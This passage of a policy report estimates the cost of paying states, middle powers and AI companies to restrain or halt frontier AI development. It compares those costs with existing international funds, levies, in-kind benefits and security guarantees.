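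Even a slight fear of AI can justify a delay this short. If frontier AI is worth $300 billion a year to the United States, a six-week delay for the whole country costs about $35 billion. To break even, the delay would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by about 7 in a million. One company's pause would cost the country less, particularly when smaller-scale research continues. The pauses therefore show that developers take the danger seriously enough to lose a few weeks, but a five-year pause would be more than 40 times as long as Anthropic's.

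Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February, when it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Its price for stopping thus seems to depend on the baseline, as a state's would. It may stop without payment when it is far ahead, but not when a rival could overtake it.

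A state might ask for much more than these companies did, or for less. A company can pause without letting in foreign inspectors or giving up any military advantage, and can resume whenever it likes, while a state would have to accept restraint for years and trust its rivals to do the same. But a state might ask for less because a government should count the lives of 340 million people as its own loss, which a company does not. Anthropic also wrote its February policy for a world in which its competitors keep going, whereas a treaty would stop them too.

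## The bill for five kinds of agreement

A company can stop developing frontier AI for six weeks at its own expense, but states that stop for years may want payment. How much they want depends largely on who else stops. The totals below are rough arithmetic from the earlier estimates and published budgets, and several of the inputs are guesses.

The first table shows what a state would forgo each year. The low and central estimates of lost income are 20% of the gains that Acemoglu and the OECD economists expect, because existing models would still provide the rest. The high estimate is the gain in Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario. The low strategic value comes from past nuclear settlements, and the central value comes from recent rises in German and Polish military spending. The high value assumes a ten-percentage-point rise in the chance that a rival dominates the state. Where an earlier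 estimate was a range, the table uses the midpoint, except for the low strategic value, which is the bottom of its range.

| | United States | China | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, low | $80 billion | $27 billion | 0.13% of GDP |
| Income, central | $540 billion | $180 billion | 0.9% of GDP |
| Income, high | $3,100 billion | $1,000 billion | 5% of GDP |
| Strategic value, low | $27 billion | $18 billion | 0.09% of GDP |
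| Strategic value, central | $570 billion | $380 billion | 1.9% of GDP |
| Strategic value, high | $1,200 billion | $800 billion | 4% of GDP |

SIPRI's figures for military spending imply a world GDP of about $115 trillion, of which the United States and China produce $50 trillion. If middle powers with AI programmes or plans, such as the EU, Japan, India and South Korea, produce $40 trillion, the remaining 150 or so states produce $25 trillion.

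### States that promise never to start

A state without a frontier programme would sell only the chance that it might have built one:

annual payment = chance of reaching the frontier × (income + strategic value − cost of the programme)

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the cost. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, asks what a coalition of the EU, Canada and Australia would need to reach the frontier. He warns that his chip numbers may be far off, but thinks they have the right order of magnitude.

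| Item | Cost over four years, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Three million AI chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they would give up | 65 |
| Buying about half of the middle powers' AI sector | 25 |
| Computing capacity until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
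| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | About 500 |

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They project that by 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, together about a twentieth of Leicht's total. They argue that a partnership of middle powers could compete without matching American spending and could recruit well, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But a state that bought one cluster and trained one model would soon fall behind again, as they accept, so Leicht's $125 billion a year is the better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier.

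At 2% of GDP, only the United States and China could pay for the programme alone, because it would take an economy of more than $6 trillion. Most governments may not want to try, either. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that countries outside the contest for global hegemony can get all the AI they need without building frontier models, because open models have repeatedly caught up within months.

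The table below is based on an assumed 1% chance (5% in the high case) that any of the 150 states, alone or together, would ever reach the frontier. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year for the whole group.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the frontier | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Income | 33 | 225 | 1,250 |
| Strategic value | 23 | 475 | 1,000 |
| Cost of the programme | 125 | 125 | 125 |
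| Payment | 0 | 6 | 106 |

In the low case, the programme would cost more than it was worth, so nobody would start it and the promise would be free. The central figure averages about $38 million a year for each state. All three figures would be lower if they counted the danger that a state would bring on itself by building frontier AI.

A fund that buys this promise cheaply in the first year should expect some states to ask for more later. A treaty would hold the frontier still, and if the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a training run that cost $6.6 billion when the treaty began would cost about $27 million five years later. Dozens of states could afford that, although they would still need the chips, which the MIRI draft would deny to states that stay out. Without a treaty, catching up gets harder as the frontier moves. According to Reed, who summarises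 a conversation with Leicht, the $500 billion grows by about $100 billion with every six months of delay.

### Middle powers that already have plans

South Korea has the clearest plan. Its government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in a frontier model in 2027, according to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). Most of the money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and participating companies would have to match the government's investment. The project accounts for half of the science ministry's 2027 AI budget request, according to The Korea Times' *Science ministry to inject $3.5 bil. to develop frontier AI model* (2026). South Korea also plans to spend another 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) on AI, chips and data centres that year, according to Stan's *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (2026).

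European plans are larger but vaguer. A public-private European Future AI Lab should open in the second quarter of 2027 with a little over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. In November 2026 the EU announced a fund for AI, quantum computing and other critical technologies, with a target of €50 billion, as WAM's *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reports. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's earlier commitments to computing infrastructure at more than €20 billion. The new fund's target is a tenth of the €500 billion that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen says European AI companies need, according to Anews' *EU needs AI investments worth €500bn, von der Leyen says* (2026).

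A state that cancels one of these programmes loses the benefits it expected but keeps the money it has not yet spent, so its loss is the difference between the two, not the budget. If South Korea planned to spend $3.5 billion on a model and expected $7 billion of benefits, cancelling would cost it $3.5 billion. If every programme is worth twice its cost, as in this example, the loss equals the budget. On that assumption, South Korea's public money for its model and the European lab's first €1 billion give a low estimate of about $5 billion a year.

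The central estimate has to include countries whose budgets are harder to estimate. South Korea's two plans come to about $19.5 billion in 2027. The EU's €70 billion, if spent over five years, would add about $15 billion a year. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed AI projects published by the American think tank CNAS, finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed. If South Korea and the EU made up all of the remaining third, the total would be about $105 billion a year. Most of that would go on chips and data centres, which could run permitted models. South Korea's frontier model accounts for 18% of its spending, and the same share of $105 billion is $19 billion. This estimate is crude, particularly because the CNAS totals mix announced investment with money already spent.

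For the high estimate, suppose the middle powers had a 20% chance of reaching the frontier while the United States and China held back. If they reached it, they would gain $2 trillion a year in income and $1.6 trillion in strategic value, less the $125 billion cost. A 20% chance of that net gain is worth $695 billion a year.

Their spending suggests that they don't believe they have such a chance. South Korea is buying 10,000 chips. Leicht thinks a serious attempt would need three million, and he concludes that governments won't make one. *Against Comparative Advantage* gives a reason to be cautious about such predictions. South Korea built a steel industry against expert advice, and by 1981 the World Bank was calling its steelmaker POSCO the most efficient in the world. However, a steelmaker could catch up with rivals whose methods changed slowly, whereas AI developers replace their best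 models several times a year.

Middle powers may also want restraint mainly from others. Twenty countries and the EU have called for measures to control frontier models (Chatham House, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates signed, although it is one of the two biggest investors in the CNAS index. Von der Leyen asked developers to pace frontier models in September (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026), and two months later she asked for the €500 billion. She might see no contradiction, since she considers access to the best models "a question of geopolitical power" (Yeni Şafak, *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*). But a fund would have to negotiate with governments that know how much others want them to stop.

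The United States could lower the price by telling its own companies not to supply other countries' sovereign AI projects. More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Withholding supply could therefore delay roughly half of the world's sovereign AI projects.

### One leading power pays the other to stop

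If the United States paid China to stop developing frontier AI but continued its own development, Chinese companies could use new American models with Washington's permission. They would then lose only part of the income that frontier AI would have brought them. The table assumes they would lose half. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of China's income from frontier AI | 14 | 90 | 500 |
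| Strategic value | 18 | 380 | 800 |
| Harm avoided | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payment | 32 | 470 | 1,300 |

Strategic value is the larger part of the total in every column, and four-fifths of it in the central one. China could replace a lost accounting program by buying an American one, but no American company would sell it the systems that guide American weapons. China's strategic loss also wouldn't be offset by an American one, as it would be if both countries stopped. And China would get little safety in return, since the United States, which has most of the world's compute, would still be building frontier AI.

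The central payment is well above China's military budget of $336 billion. On paper the United States could afford it, because the same method values an equivalent American lead at $570 billion. But China could use the money to more than double its military spending, so the United States would be funding a buildup that could offset the AI lead it had bought.

If China paid the United States instead, the same assumptions would give $67 billion, $840 billion and $2,750 billion. The United States would also lose foreign customers for its AI, so these figures are probably too low.

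### Everyone stops together

A joint halt removes all but a tenth of the strategic loss, assuming the 10% chance of cheating used earlier. It also makes everybody safer. If a country's lives are worth 160 times its annual GDP, as before, lowering the annual chance of everyone there dying by 1 in 10,000 is worth 1.6% of GDP a year.

The low case below assumes that the halt lowers the annual chance by 1 in 1,000, as in the earlier example of a five-year pause that removes a tenth of a 5% risk. The central case assumes a tenth of that reduction, and the high case assumes none. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

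| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual fall in the chance of losing everyone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| United States: income | 80 | 540 | 3,100 |
| United States: strategic value | 3 | 57 | 120 |
| United States: harm avoided | 4,800 | 480 | 0 |
| Payment to the United States | 0 | 117 | 3,220 |
| China: income | 27 | 180 | 1,000 |
| China: strategic value | 2 | 38 | 80 |
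| China: harm avoided | 3,200 | 320 | 0 |
| Payment to China | 0 | 0 | 1,080 |
| Payment to all other states | 0 | 25 | 801 |
| Total | 0 | 142 | 5,100 |

In the central and high columns, the payments to other states are the sums worked out above for the middle powers and the 150 states without programmes. Once the two leading powers have stopped, the rest can ask to be compensated only for what they might have built themselves. In the low column they ask for nothing. If the middle powers' own programmes added even a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each year, that would cost them about $6 billion, more than the $5 billion they would gain from the programmes.

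A government that expected the high income of $3,100 billion would still need no payment if it also believed in the 1-in-1,000 reduction, so the zero in the low column doesn't depend on low expectations for AI. The $5.1 trillion in the high column applies only if governments expect an enormous boom and see no danger in it.

In the central case, the United States is $117 billion short and China comes out $102 billion ahead, so China could cover most of the American shortfall. Neither government seems likely to agree to that. This difference between the countries follows from assuming that frontier AI would raise American income by twice the percentage it would raise Chinese income, and that both countries value safety equally in proportion to GDP. If the Chinese gave more weight to growth because they are poorer, as Jones's model suggests they should, China's surplus would shrink or disappear.

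### Buying out the companies

Governments could also buy out the owners of AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI would be the obvious purchases, since investors value both mainly for their AI.

Anthropic's market value was about $1.63 trillion on December 3, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That figure apparently leaves out stock options and restricted shares, which a buyer would also have to pay for. When the company went public in November at $83 a share, it was worth $1.1 trillion without them and $1.5 trillion with them, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. At the December price of $122.18, the value with them included would be $2.2 trillion.

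The price of such a company can change faster than governments can negotiate. On November 25 Anthropic's shares reached $73.85, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, nearly $900 billion more than eight days earlier. Announcing a buy-out would raise the price again. Anthropic sold only about 6% of its shares, 1.127 billion, in its public offering (Anthropic, 2026), and the owners of the rest might hold out for more.

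OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion in November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, which relies on unnamed sources. Chinese developers seem to be much cheaper. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion in October. If investors received a tenth to a fifth of the company for that amount, DeepSeek would be worth $60 billion to $120 billion.

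Three versions of a buy-out give these costs, assuming that governments borrow the money at 3% and never repay it:

| | What governments pay for | Total | Annual interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Half the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, at Anthropic's November low | $1.3 trillion | $39 billion |
| Central | Both companies at 30% above their latest values, and $50 billion for middle powers' AI companies | $4.5 trillion | $136 billion |
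| High | All of the above, Anthropic's infrastructure commitments, and a third of the value of Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX | $8.6 trillion | $257 billion |

The low version leaves the companies in private hands and compensates shareholders for the models they could no longer develop. Half is a guess, but existing models are worth something, since Anthropic's annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October.

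The high version includes the nearly $901 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on infrastructure, according to Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*. A new owner would have to honour those contracts or pay to cancel them, but could recover some of the money by renting out the computers. The high version also compensates shareholders of companies that supply or fund the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* values Microsoft at $3.8 trillion, Nvidia at $3.6 trillion and SpaceX, which has merged with Elon Musk's xAI, at $1.95 trillion. Including Google and Meta would raise the cost further. A treaty would certainly affect these shareholders. On November 5, fear of closer scrutiny after the American midterm elections was enough to wipe trillions of dollars off market values, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1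 trillion IPO valuation in test of Wall Street’s AI fervor* (2026).

A buy-out would not stop anyone from developing frontier AI. The former owners of Anthropic and OpenAI would have $4.5 trillion in cash, and their best researchers could start another laboratory immediately. Governments would also have to ban the work, and with a ban they would not need to own the companies. Japan had a similar experience in 2024, when a state-backed fund paid $6 billion for JSR, which makes light-sensitive coatings for chip production. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* argues that owning JSR gave Tokyo little that it didn't already have through its export laws. By May 2026 the fund was reportedly considering selling the company.

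Compensating investors could keep them from blocking the treaty, and American courts might order some compensation anyway. These payments would not cover customers' losses or the loss of strategic value. They also overlap with payments to states, because a country's forgone income includes its companies' profits. If the US government bought Anthropic from American shareholders, the money would move from taxpayers to investors without leaving the country. An international fund should therefore not add the $136 billion to the cost of a joint halt.

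### The totals

For scale, 1% of a $30 trillion economy is $300 billion a year, about 2,300 times the $128 million that the Multilateral Fund approves in an average year. The next table gives the totals in billions of dollars a year, with each total as a multiple of the Fund's average annual approvals in brackets.

| Agreement | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| States without programmes promise not to start | 0 (0) | 6 (45) | 106 (830) |
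| Middle powers stop their programmes | 5 (40) | 19 (150) | 695 (5,400) |
| The United States pays China to stop and continues itself | 32 (250) | 470 (3,700) | 1,300 (10,000) |
| Everyone stops together | 0 (0) | 142 (1,100) | 5,100 (40,000) |
| Governments buy out the companies | 39 (300) | 136 (1,100) | 257 (2,000) |

In the central estimates, paying the whole world to stop costs less than a third as much as paying China alone, because China loses little strategic value and becomes safer in a joint halt, but not if it stops alone. In the high estimates, paying the whole world costs more than paying China alone, because a joint halt is assumed to make nobody safer and the United States must also be compensated for giving up a boom.

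The buy-out has the narrowest cost range, mainly because share prices already average investors' guesses about the future. A government with unusually high hopes for AI would ask for much more than the shareholders.

### Which assumption matters most

Under a joint halt, the United States would lose $597 billion a year in income and strategic value and avoid $480 billion of harm. The central estimate of the payment is the difference between these amounts, which is small relative to either, so if the income were 10% higher, the payment would rise by 46%.

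The next table changes one assumption at a time for the United States in a joint halt. It gives present values at a 3% discount rate, because the length of the agreement affects the total more than it affects the annual payment. Under the central assumptions, the United States would need $0.54 trillion for a five-year halt.

| Assumption | Changed to | Price, in trillions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
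| Growth effect | None, and the low income | 0 |
| | Growth one percentage point higher for 20 years | 27 |
| Length of restraint | One year | 0.11 |
| | Permanent | 3.9 |
| Annual fall in the chance of losing everyone | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| | None | 2.7 |
| Baseline | Others would hold back even if the United States refused | 4.4 |

The growth effect matters most. It raises the price of the same five-year halt about fiftyfold, from $0.54 trillion to $27 trillion.

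The price is eight times higher if the baseline is that other states would hold back anyway. The United States could then gain the full $570 billion of strategic value each year by refusing. The calculation also assumes that joining would avoid only a third as much harm, the same proportion as in the earlier made-up example. A permanent halt costs about seven times as much as a five-year one.

The probability of catastrophe can raise the price less than the growth effect can, because a government can't assign the danger a probability below zero. But a strong enough belief in the danger could reduce even the largest bill to zero. Assuming 20 years of faster growth, the American price would fall to zero if the halt lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 1.3 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 0.7% over five years.

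## What a fund could raise, and what could be paid in kind

The central estimate for a joint halt is $142 billion a year. Governments raise sums of that size together, but they have never done so for a single treaty. In November 2026 they gave the Multilateral Fund much less than its experts had recommended. The table compares the central estimates for the five agreements with sums that states have provided.

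| Billions of dollars a year | Fund, transfer or agreement | Years | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Global Environment Facility | 2026–2030 | Mostly grants |
| 2.4 | Green Climate Fund | 2024–2027 | Nearly all grants from donors, passed on as grants and loans |
| 6 | Agreement: states without programmes promise not to start | – | – |
| 8 | Donors' money for the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries | 2025–2028 | Mostly grants from donors, passed on as grants and cheap loans |
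| 19 | Agreement: middle powers stop their programmes | – | – |
| 136 | Agreement: governments buy out the companies | – | – |
| 142 | Agreement: everyone stops together | – | – |
| 174 | All development aid from the OECD's donors | 2025 | Grants, and the gift part of loans |
| 330 | The Marshall Plan, at the same share of today's American output | 1948–1952 | About nine-tenths grants |
| 470 | Agreement: the United States pays China to stop | – | – |
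| 650, once | IMF allocation of reserves | 2021 | Neither grant nor loan |

### What the existing funds can teach

The environmental funds are small. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for conservation, pollution control and climate projects, has $3.9 billion to spend between July 2026 and June 2030, based on donors' initial pledges. It has provided a little over $27 billion in three decades, according to GEF (2026).

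The Green Climate Fund is bigger but has had trouble keeping its donors. *Status of Pledges and Contributions (Initial Resource Mobilization)* (Green Climate Fund, 2026) lists $10.6 billion of pledges for 2024–2027, about two-thirds of it from Germany, Britain, France and Japan. Britain halved its pledge to £0.8 billion in May 2026, according to *DAILY UPDATES* (GCF Watch, 2026), which leaves about $9.6 billion. The United States had already withdrawn $4 billion of promises in February 2025. No donor had rescinded a pledge to the fund before, according to *Trump reneges on $4B in Green Climate Fund financing* (Mersie, 2025). The United States then left the fund altogether in January 2026 (Green Climate Fund, 2026). The next round will cover 2028 to 2031, and Solomon Islands was the first country to pledge to it (Green Climate Fund, 2026). Climate Funds Update (2026) describes the landscape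 for public climate finance as worsening.

A state considering a five-year agreement would notice this record and might ask the payers to deposit a year or two of payments with a neutral bank, which would release the money as inspectors confirmed compliance. The deposit would protect the state against a change of government in a paying country without giving it the whole sum in advance.

Donors pledged $23.7 billion in December 2024 to the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. The fund expects to provide $100 billion over three years, because it also borrows from investors and lends out repayments on its old loans. A fund that compensated states for lost income couldn't raise extra money this way, because the states wouldn't repay it.

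Development aid, one guide to what donors could raise together, came to $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of the donors' combined income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The United States cut its own aid by 56.9% that year. Paying for a joint halt out of aid budgets would leave less than a fifth of the money for everything else. Donors could afford both by giving 0.7% of their income, as the UN asks of rich countries, which would raise about $470 billion a year, but only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave that much in 2025.

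The Marshall Plan is evidence that a government will sometimes pay on a larger scale. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion, roughly 1.1% of American output in those years. The same share today would be $330 billion a year, more than twice the central cost of a joint halt. But Congress approved the plan partly to keep Western Europe out of the Soviet sphere. To pay China to stop, Congress would have to approve giving 1.6% of output a year to the rival itself.

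The IMF's allocation is the largest sum in the table and probably the least useful. In August 2021 the IMF created $650 billion of *special drawing rights*, a reserve asset that governments can exchange for dollars or euros, and divided it among its members in proportion to their shares in the institution. No parliament had to fund this. But a government that exchanges its drawing rights pays interest on them, so it gains only the interest it saves compared with ordinary borrowing. A poor country that exchanges $1 billion of them at 3% instead of borrowing at 10% saves $70 million a year. The United States and China already borrow cheaply, so they would gain almost nothing.

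The table makes the buy-out look more affordable than it is, because governments would first have to borrow $4.5 trillion, about seven times the IMF's allocation. The high estimates are even further from anything states have done together. A joint halt at $5.1 trillion a year would cost 29 times as much as all development aid.

### Who would be paying whom

The states rich enough to fill a large fund are mostly the ones whose restraint matters most, and a country cannot compensate itself. The G7 countries gave 69.1% of all aid in 2025, by the OECD's count, and the United States and China produce 43% of the world's output.

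In the central estimate of a joint halt, the fund would need $117 billion for the United States, nothing for China, and $25 billion for all other countries combined. If every country contributed in proportion to its GDP, the United States, which produces 26% of world output, would pay in $37 billion and so receive only $80 billion net. For it to receive the full $117 billion net, the fund would have to grow to $192 billion, $50 billion of which would be the United States' own contribution returned to it.

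Exempting the United States from contributing would avoid sending its money through the fund and back, and would keep the fund at $142 billion. But German and Japanese legislators would then have to explain why their voters were paying a richer country that would also become safer.

On paper, they could justify paying the $117 billion. In the central case, the halt gives each country a reduction in danger worth 1.6% of its GDP a year and costs most of them about 0.9% in lost income from AI. Countries other than the United States and China would gain a net $450 billion or so a year, and China another $102 billion, before counting any strategic value. But most of that gain is a slightly lower chance of dying, which doesn't give governments any money to pay with.

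In the high case, the United States and China would together want $4.3 trillion a year, or 6.6% of the output of all other countries. No plausible group of outsiders would pay that. Neither country could compensate the other, because both would lose by stopping.

The problem largely disappears when the buyers and sellers are different countries. Paying the central price for the middle powers and the 150 states without programmes would cost the United States and China $25 billion in total, or 0.05% of their combined output.

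### Taxing AI to pay for restraint

A fund could try to raise its money from the AI industry. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) examines the budgets of 20 international organisations and recommends charging members according to how much they benefit. For example, the International Maritime Organization charges each member by the tonnage of its merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization by its share of trade. Curl warns against relying on voluntary contributions, as the World Health Organization does for more than 75% of its budget, because an AI body would often have to make decisions that upset its donors.

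A shipping regulator can fairly charge its members by tonnage, and the obvious equivalent for AI is computing capacity. The United States has about three-quarters of that capacity, so it would pay roughly $107 billion of the $142 billion bill and get $117 billion back. Charging by computing capacity would therefore make the circularity worse.

A levy on investment would have the same problem, because a halt could shrink the spending it taxes. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026. A 1% levy on that would raise about $7 billion, enough to cover the central price for states that promise never to start. Paying for a joint halt would take a 20% levy if the companies kept building. If the halt cut their spending in half, it would take 39%, and a 1% levy would raise less than $4 billion. A halt would reduce revenue from a tax on sales less,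 because the draft treaty lets companies keep selling access to existing models. A 5% tax on Anthropic's annualized revenue of $81 billion would raise about $4 billion.

Governments could also auction permits for large training runs. Suppose developers would make 100 such runs a year if permits were free, and every permit withheld adds $10 million to the price of the others. Selling 50 permits at $500 million each would raise $25 billion. Selling only 10 would push the price up to $900 million but raise just $9 billion. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave no permits to sell, since it bans every run above its cap. A fund that depended on these auctions would have a financial reason to let some of the dangerous work continue.

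Permits to operate chips would be a steadier source. The earlier estimates of China's share imply that the world had about 25 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Charging $1,000 a year for each, about 3% of the chip's price, would raise $25 billion a year if all of them stayed in use. That happens to equal the combined central price for the middle powers and the states without programmes. American companies would pay most of it, but the money would not simply return to them, because it would buy other countries' restraint rather than their own.

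*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. On its illustrative scale, a company owes nothing on annual profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profit above that. With world output at $115 trillion, a company that made $500 billion a year would give less than $4 billion, while one that made $2 trillion would give about $180 billion. The second company could finance a joint halt by itself, but it would probably exist only if frontier AI development had not been halted.

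### The UN's proposed fund

The UN has its own plan for an AI fund, but that fund is meant to spread AI. An advisory body recommended it in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide", and *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025) then studied what countries need. In February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries (*UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, News, 2026). In July he was still promising to present recommendations soon (*Guterres*, Global Issues, 2026).

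Shared among 150 states, $3 billion would be $20 million each. That is about half the central estimate of one year's payment to each state for promising never to start a frontier programme. Curl thinks a body for sharing AI's benefits would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and more if it had to build the internet connections that some regions lack. The UN may struggle to raise even $1 billion a year. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) reports that Guterres warned in January 2026 that the UN risked "imminent financial collapse", partly because of unpaid dues.

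The United Nations study sorts countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable electricity and almost no AI specialists to those that train their own general-purpose models. It describes what a country needs to move up to the next tier. The first three steps mostly involve learning to adapt and use AI, but the last includes acquiring the capacity to train large models, which is what a restraint agreement would try to prevent.

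A fund could serve both aims by paying for the first three steps on condition that the recipient does not take the fourth. Many countries are so far from the fourth step that they would give up little by promising not to take it. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

### When a gift is cheaper than cash

Payment in kind makes sense when the good or service is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to share the benefits of AI: resources for developing it, access to finished systems, and money. It suggests that states with frontier AI could make these benefits conditional on following safety rules.

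Suppose American models would be worth $10 billion a year to a country's companies, and serving those companies would cost $2 billion. If export rules currently block the models, giving the companies free access provides $10 billion in value at a cost of $2 billion. But if the companies can already buy the service for $6 billion, free access saves them $6 billion and costs the American provider $6 billion in sales, so a $6 billion cash payment would work just as well.

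Dennis and colleagues raise a similar worry, that companies may spread AI widely without any help. People in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, so the countries that would gain most from a gift of access are the ones that can't buy it now. Some would first need electricity and internet connections. Others, China above all, can't buy the best American technology because the US government doesn't trust them with it, and that distrust would also make the gift hard to approve.

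### Access to models and chips

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Chips for Peace* (2024) by Cullen O'Keefe, who also led the work on the windfall clause. *Chips for Peace* proposes a coalition of states that would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and together prevent outsiders from undercutting them. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully.

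Atoms for Peace also shows the risk that aid given in kind will be diverted to weapons. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. With AI, the equivalent risk depends on the form of the gift.

A provider can give access to a model over the internet without handing over the model itself. It can then cut the recipient off for breaking the agreement. This helps enforcement but makes the access less valuable, because the provider could also cut it off in an unrelated quarrel. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones. Some of the model's capability would still spread to others. Curl notes that AI companies fear others will use access to their models to train competitors.

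Handing over the model's parameters reverses these advantages. The recipient can run the model for as long as it has the computers, so it doesn't have to trust the giver. But the giver then has nothing left to withhold and can't stop the recipient from removing safeguards or training the model further in secret.

Chips are a riskier form of payment than they seem. The central payment for states that never start averages about $38 million a year per state, which would buy roughly 1,200 H100s. That is far too few for a frontier model, but they could exceed the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in under ten days.

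The MIRI Technical Governance Team would instead let members use the coalition's own supervised computing clusters for socially beneficial work. The coalition could see what ran on them and stop a forbidden training run. Recipients would still get medical research or weather forecasts. Because chips wear out and become obsolete, recipients would also have a reason to stay on good terms with the coalition that replaced them. A state that left would lose access and would also have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large clusters.

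MIRI's team would also have richer members help poorer ones with the cost of joining. It expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring other states is expensive relative to their economies. Like the Multilateral Fund, this help would cover only incremental costs, and it would be cheap. Curl estimates that an international body to enforce AI standards would cost $50 million to $500 million a year.

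For most of the 150 states without frontier AI programmes, supervised compute and help with inspections could probably replace cash altogether. These offers are unlikely to satisfy the United States, which already owns most of the chips, or China, which would mainly need compensation for lost strategic value.

### Security and shared control

A security guarantee costs little as long as it deters attack. If a promise to defend an ally raises the giver's annual chance of having to fight a $1 trillion war by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost is $1 billion a year, while the ally may value the protection at tens of billions. Guarantees also don't spread AI capability, unless the giver includes advanced cyber tools.

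Security guarantees are hard to trust. Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons in return for assurances from Russia, among others, and Russia later invaded. Guarantees have worked better within alliances. In 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have separated plutonium for bombs, after the United States threatened to reconsider their relationship. American troops were stationed in South Korea, so both the protection and the threat to withdraw it were believable. The same approach might persuade some middle powers to drop frontier programmes. It would do little to persuade China, because the United States would be offering the protection and is the country China most wants protection from.

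Shared control addresses China's strategic loss more directly. If the two countries jointly owned a laboratory and neither could run its models without the other's consent, neither would get ahead through it. Splitting the necessary cryptographic keys between them would make the consent requirement fairly credible, provided that each could also verify that the other had no second laboratory.

The danger of a joint AI laboratory is that its staff could take what they learn home. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He left with centrifuge designs that Pakistan used for its bomb, and he later sold them to other countries. A joint laboratory would deliberately employ engineers from both rivals, and after a few years each country would have a trained team that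 it could put to work if the partnership ended.

Giving the middle powers a vote on the draft treaty's limits would be a more modest form of shared control. It would cost Washington and Beijing no money and would not spread knowledge of how to build AI, but it would make the limits slower to change. A country wary of giving up its own programme might value a vote more than the few billion dollars the programme is worth.

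### The fur seal treaty

An older treaty paid states for restraint with a share of future profits. Fur seals in the North Pacific breed on a few islands, mostly American and Russian. In the late nineteenth century, Canadian and Japanese hunters shot them at sea. Many of the bodies sank, and many of the seals killed were nursing mothers. The herd on the American islands had fallen from perhaps two million to a few hundred thousand at most by 1911, when the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (for Canada) agreed to ban hunting at sea.

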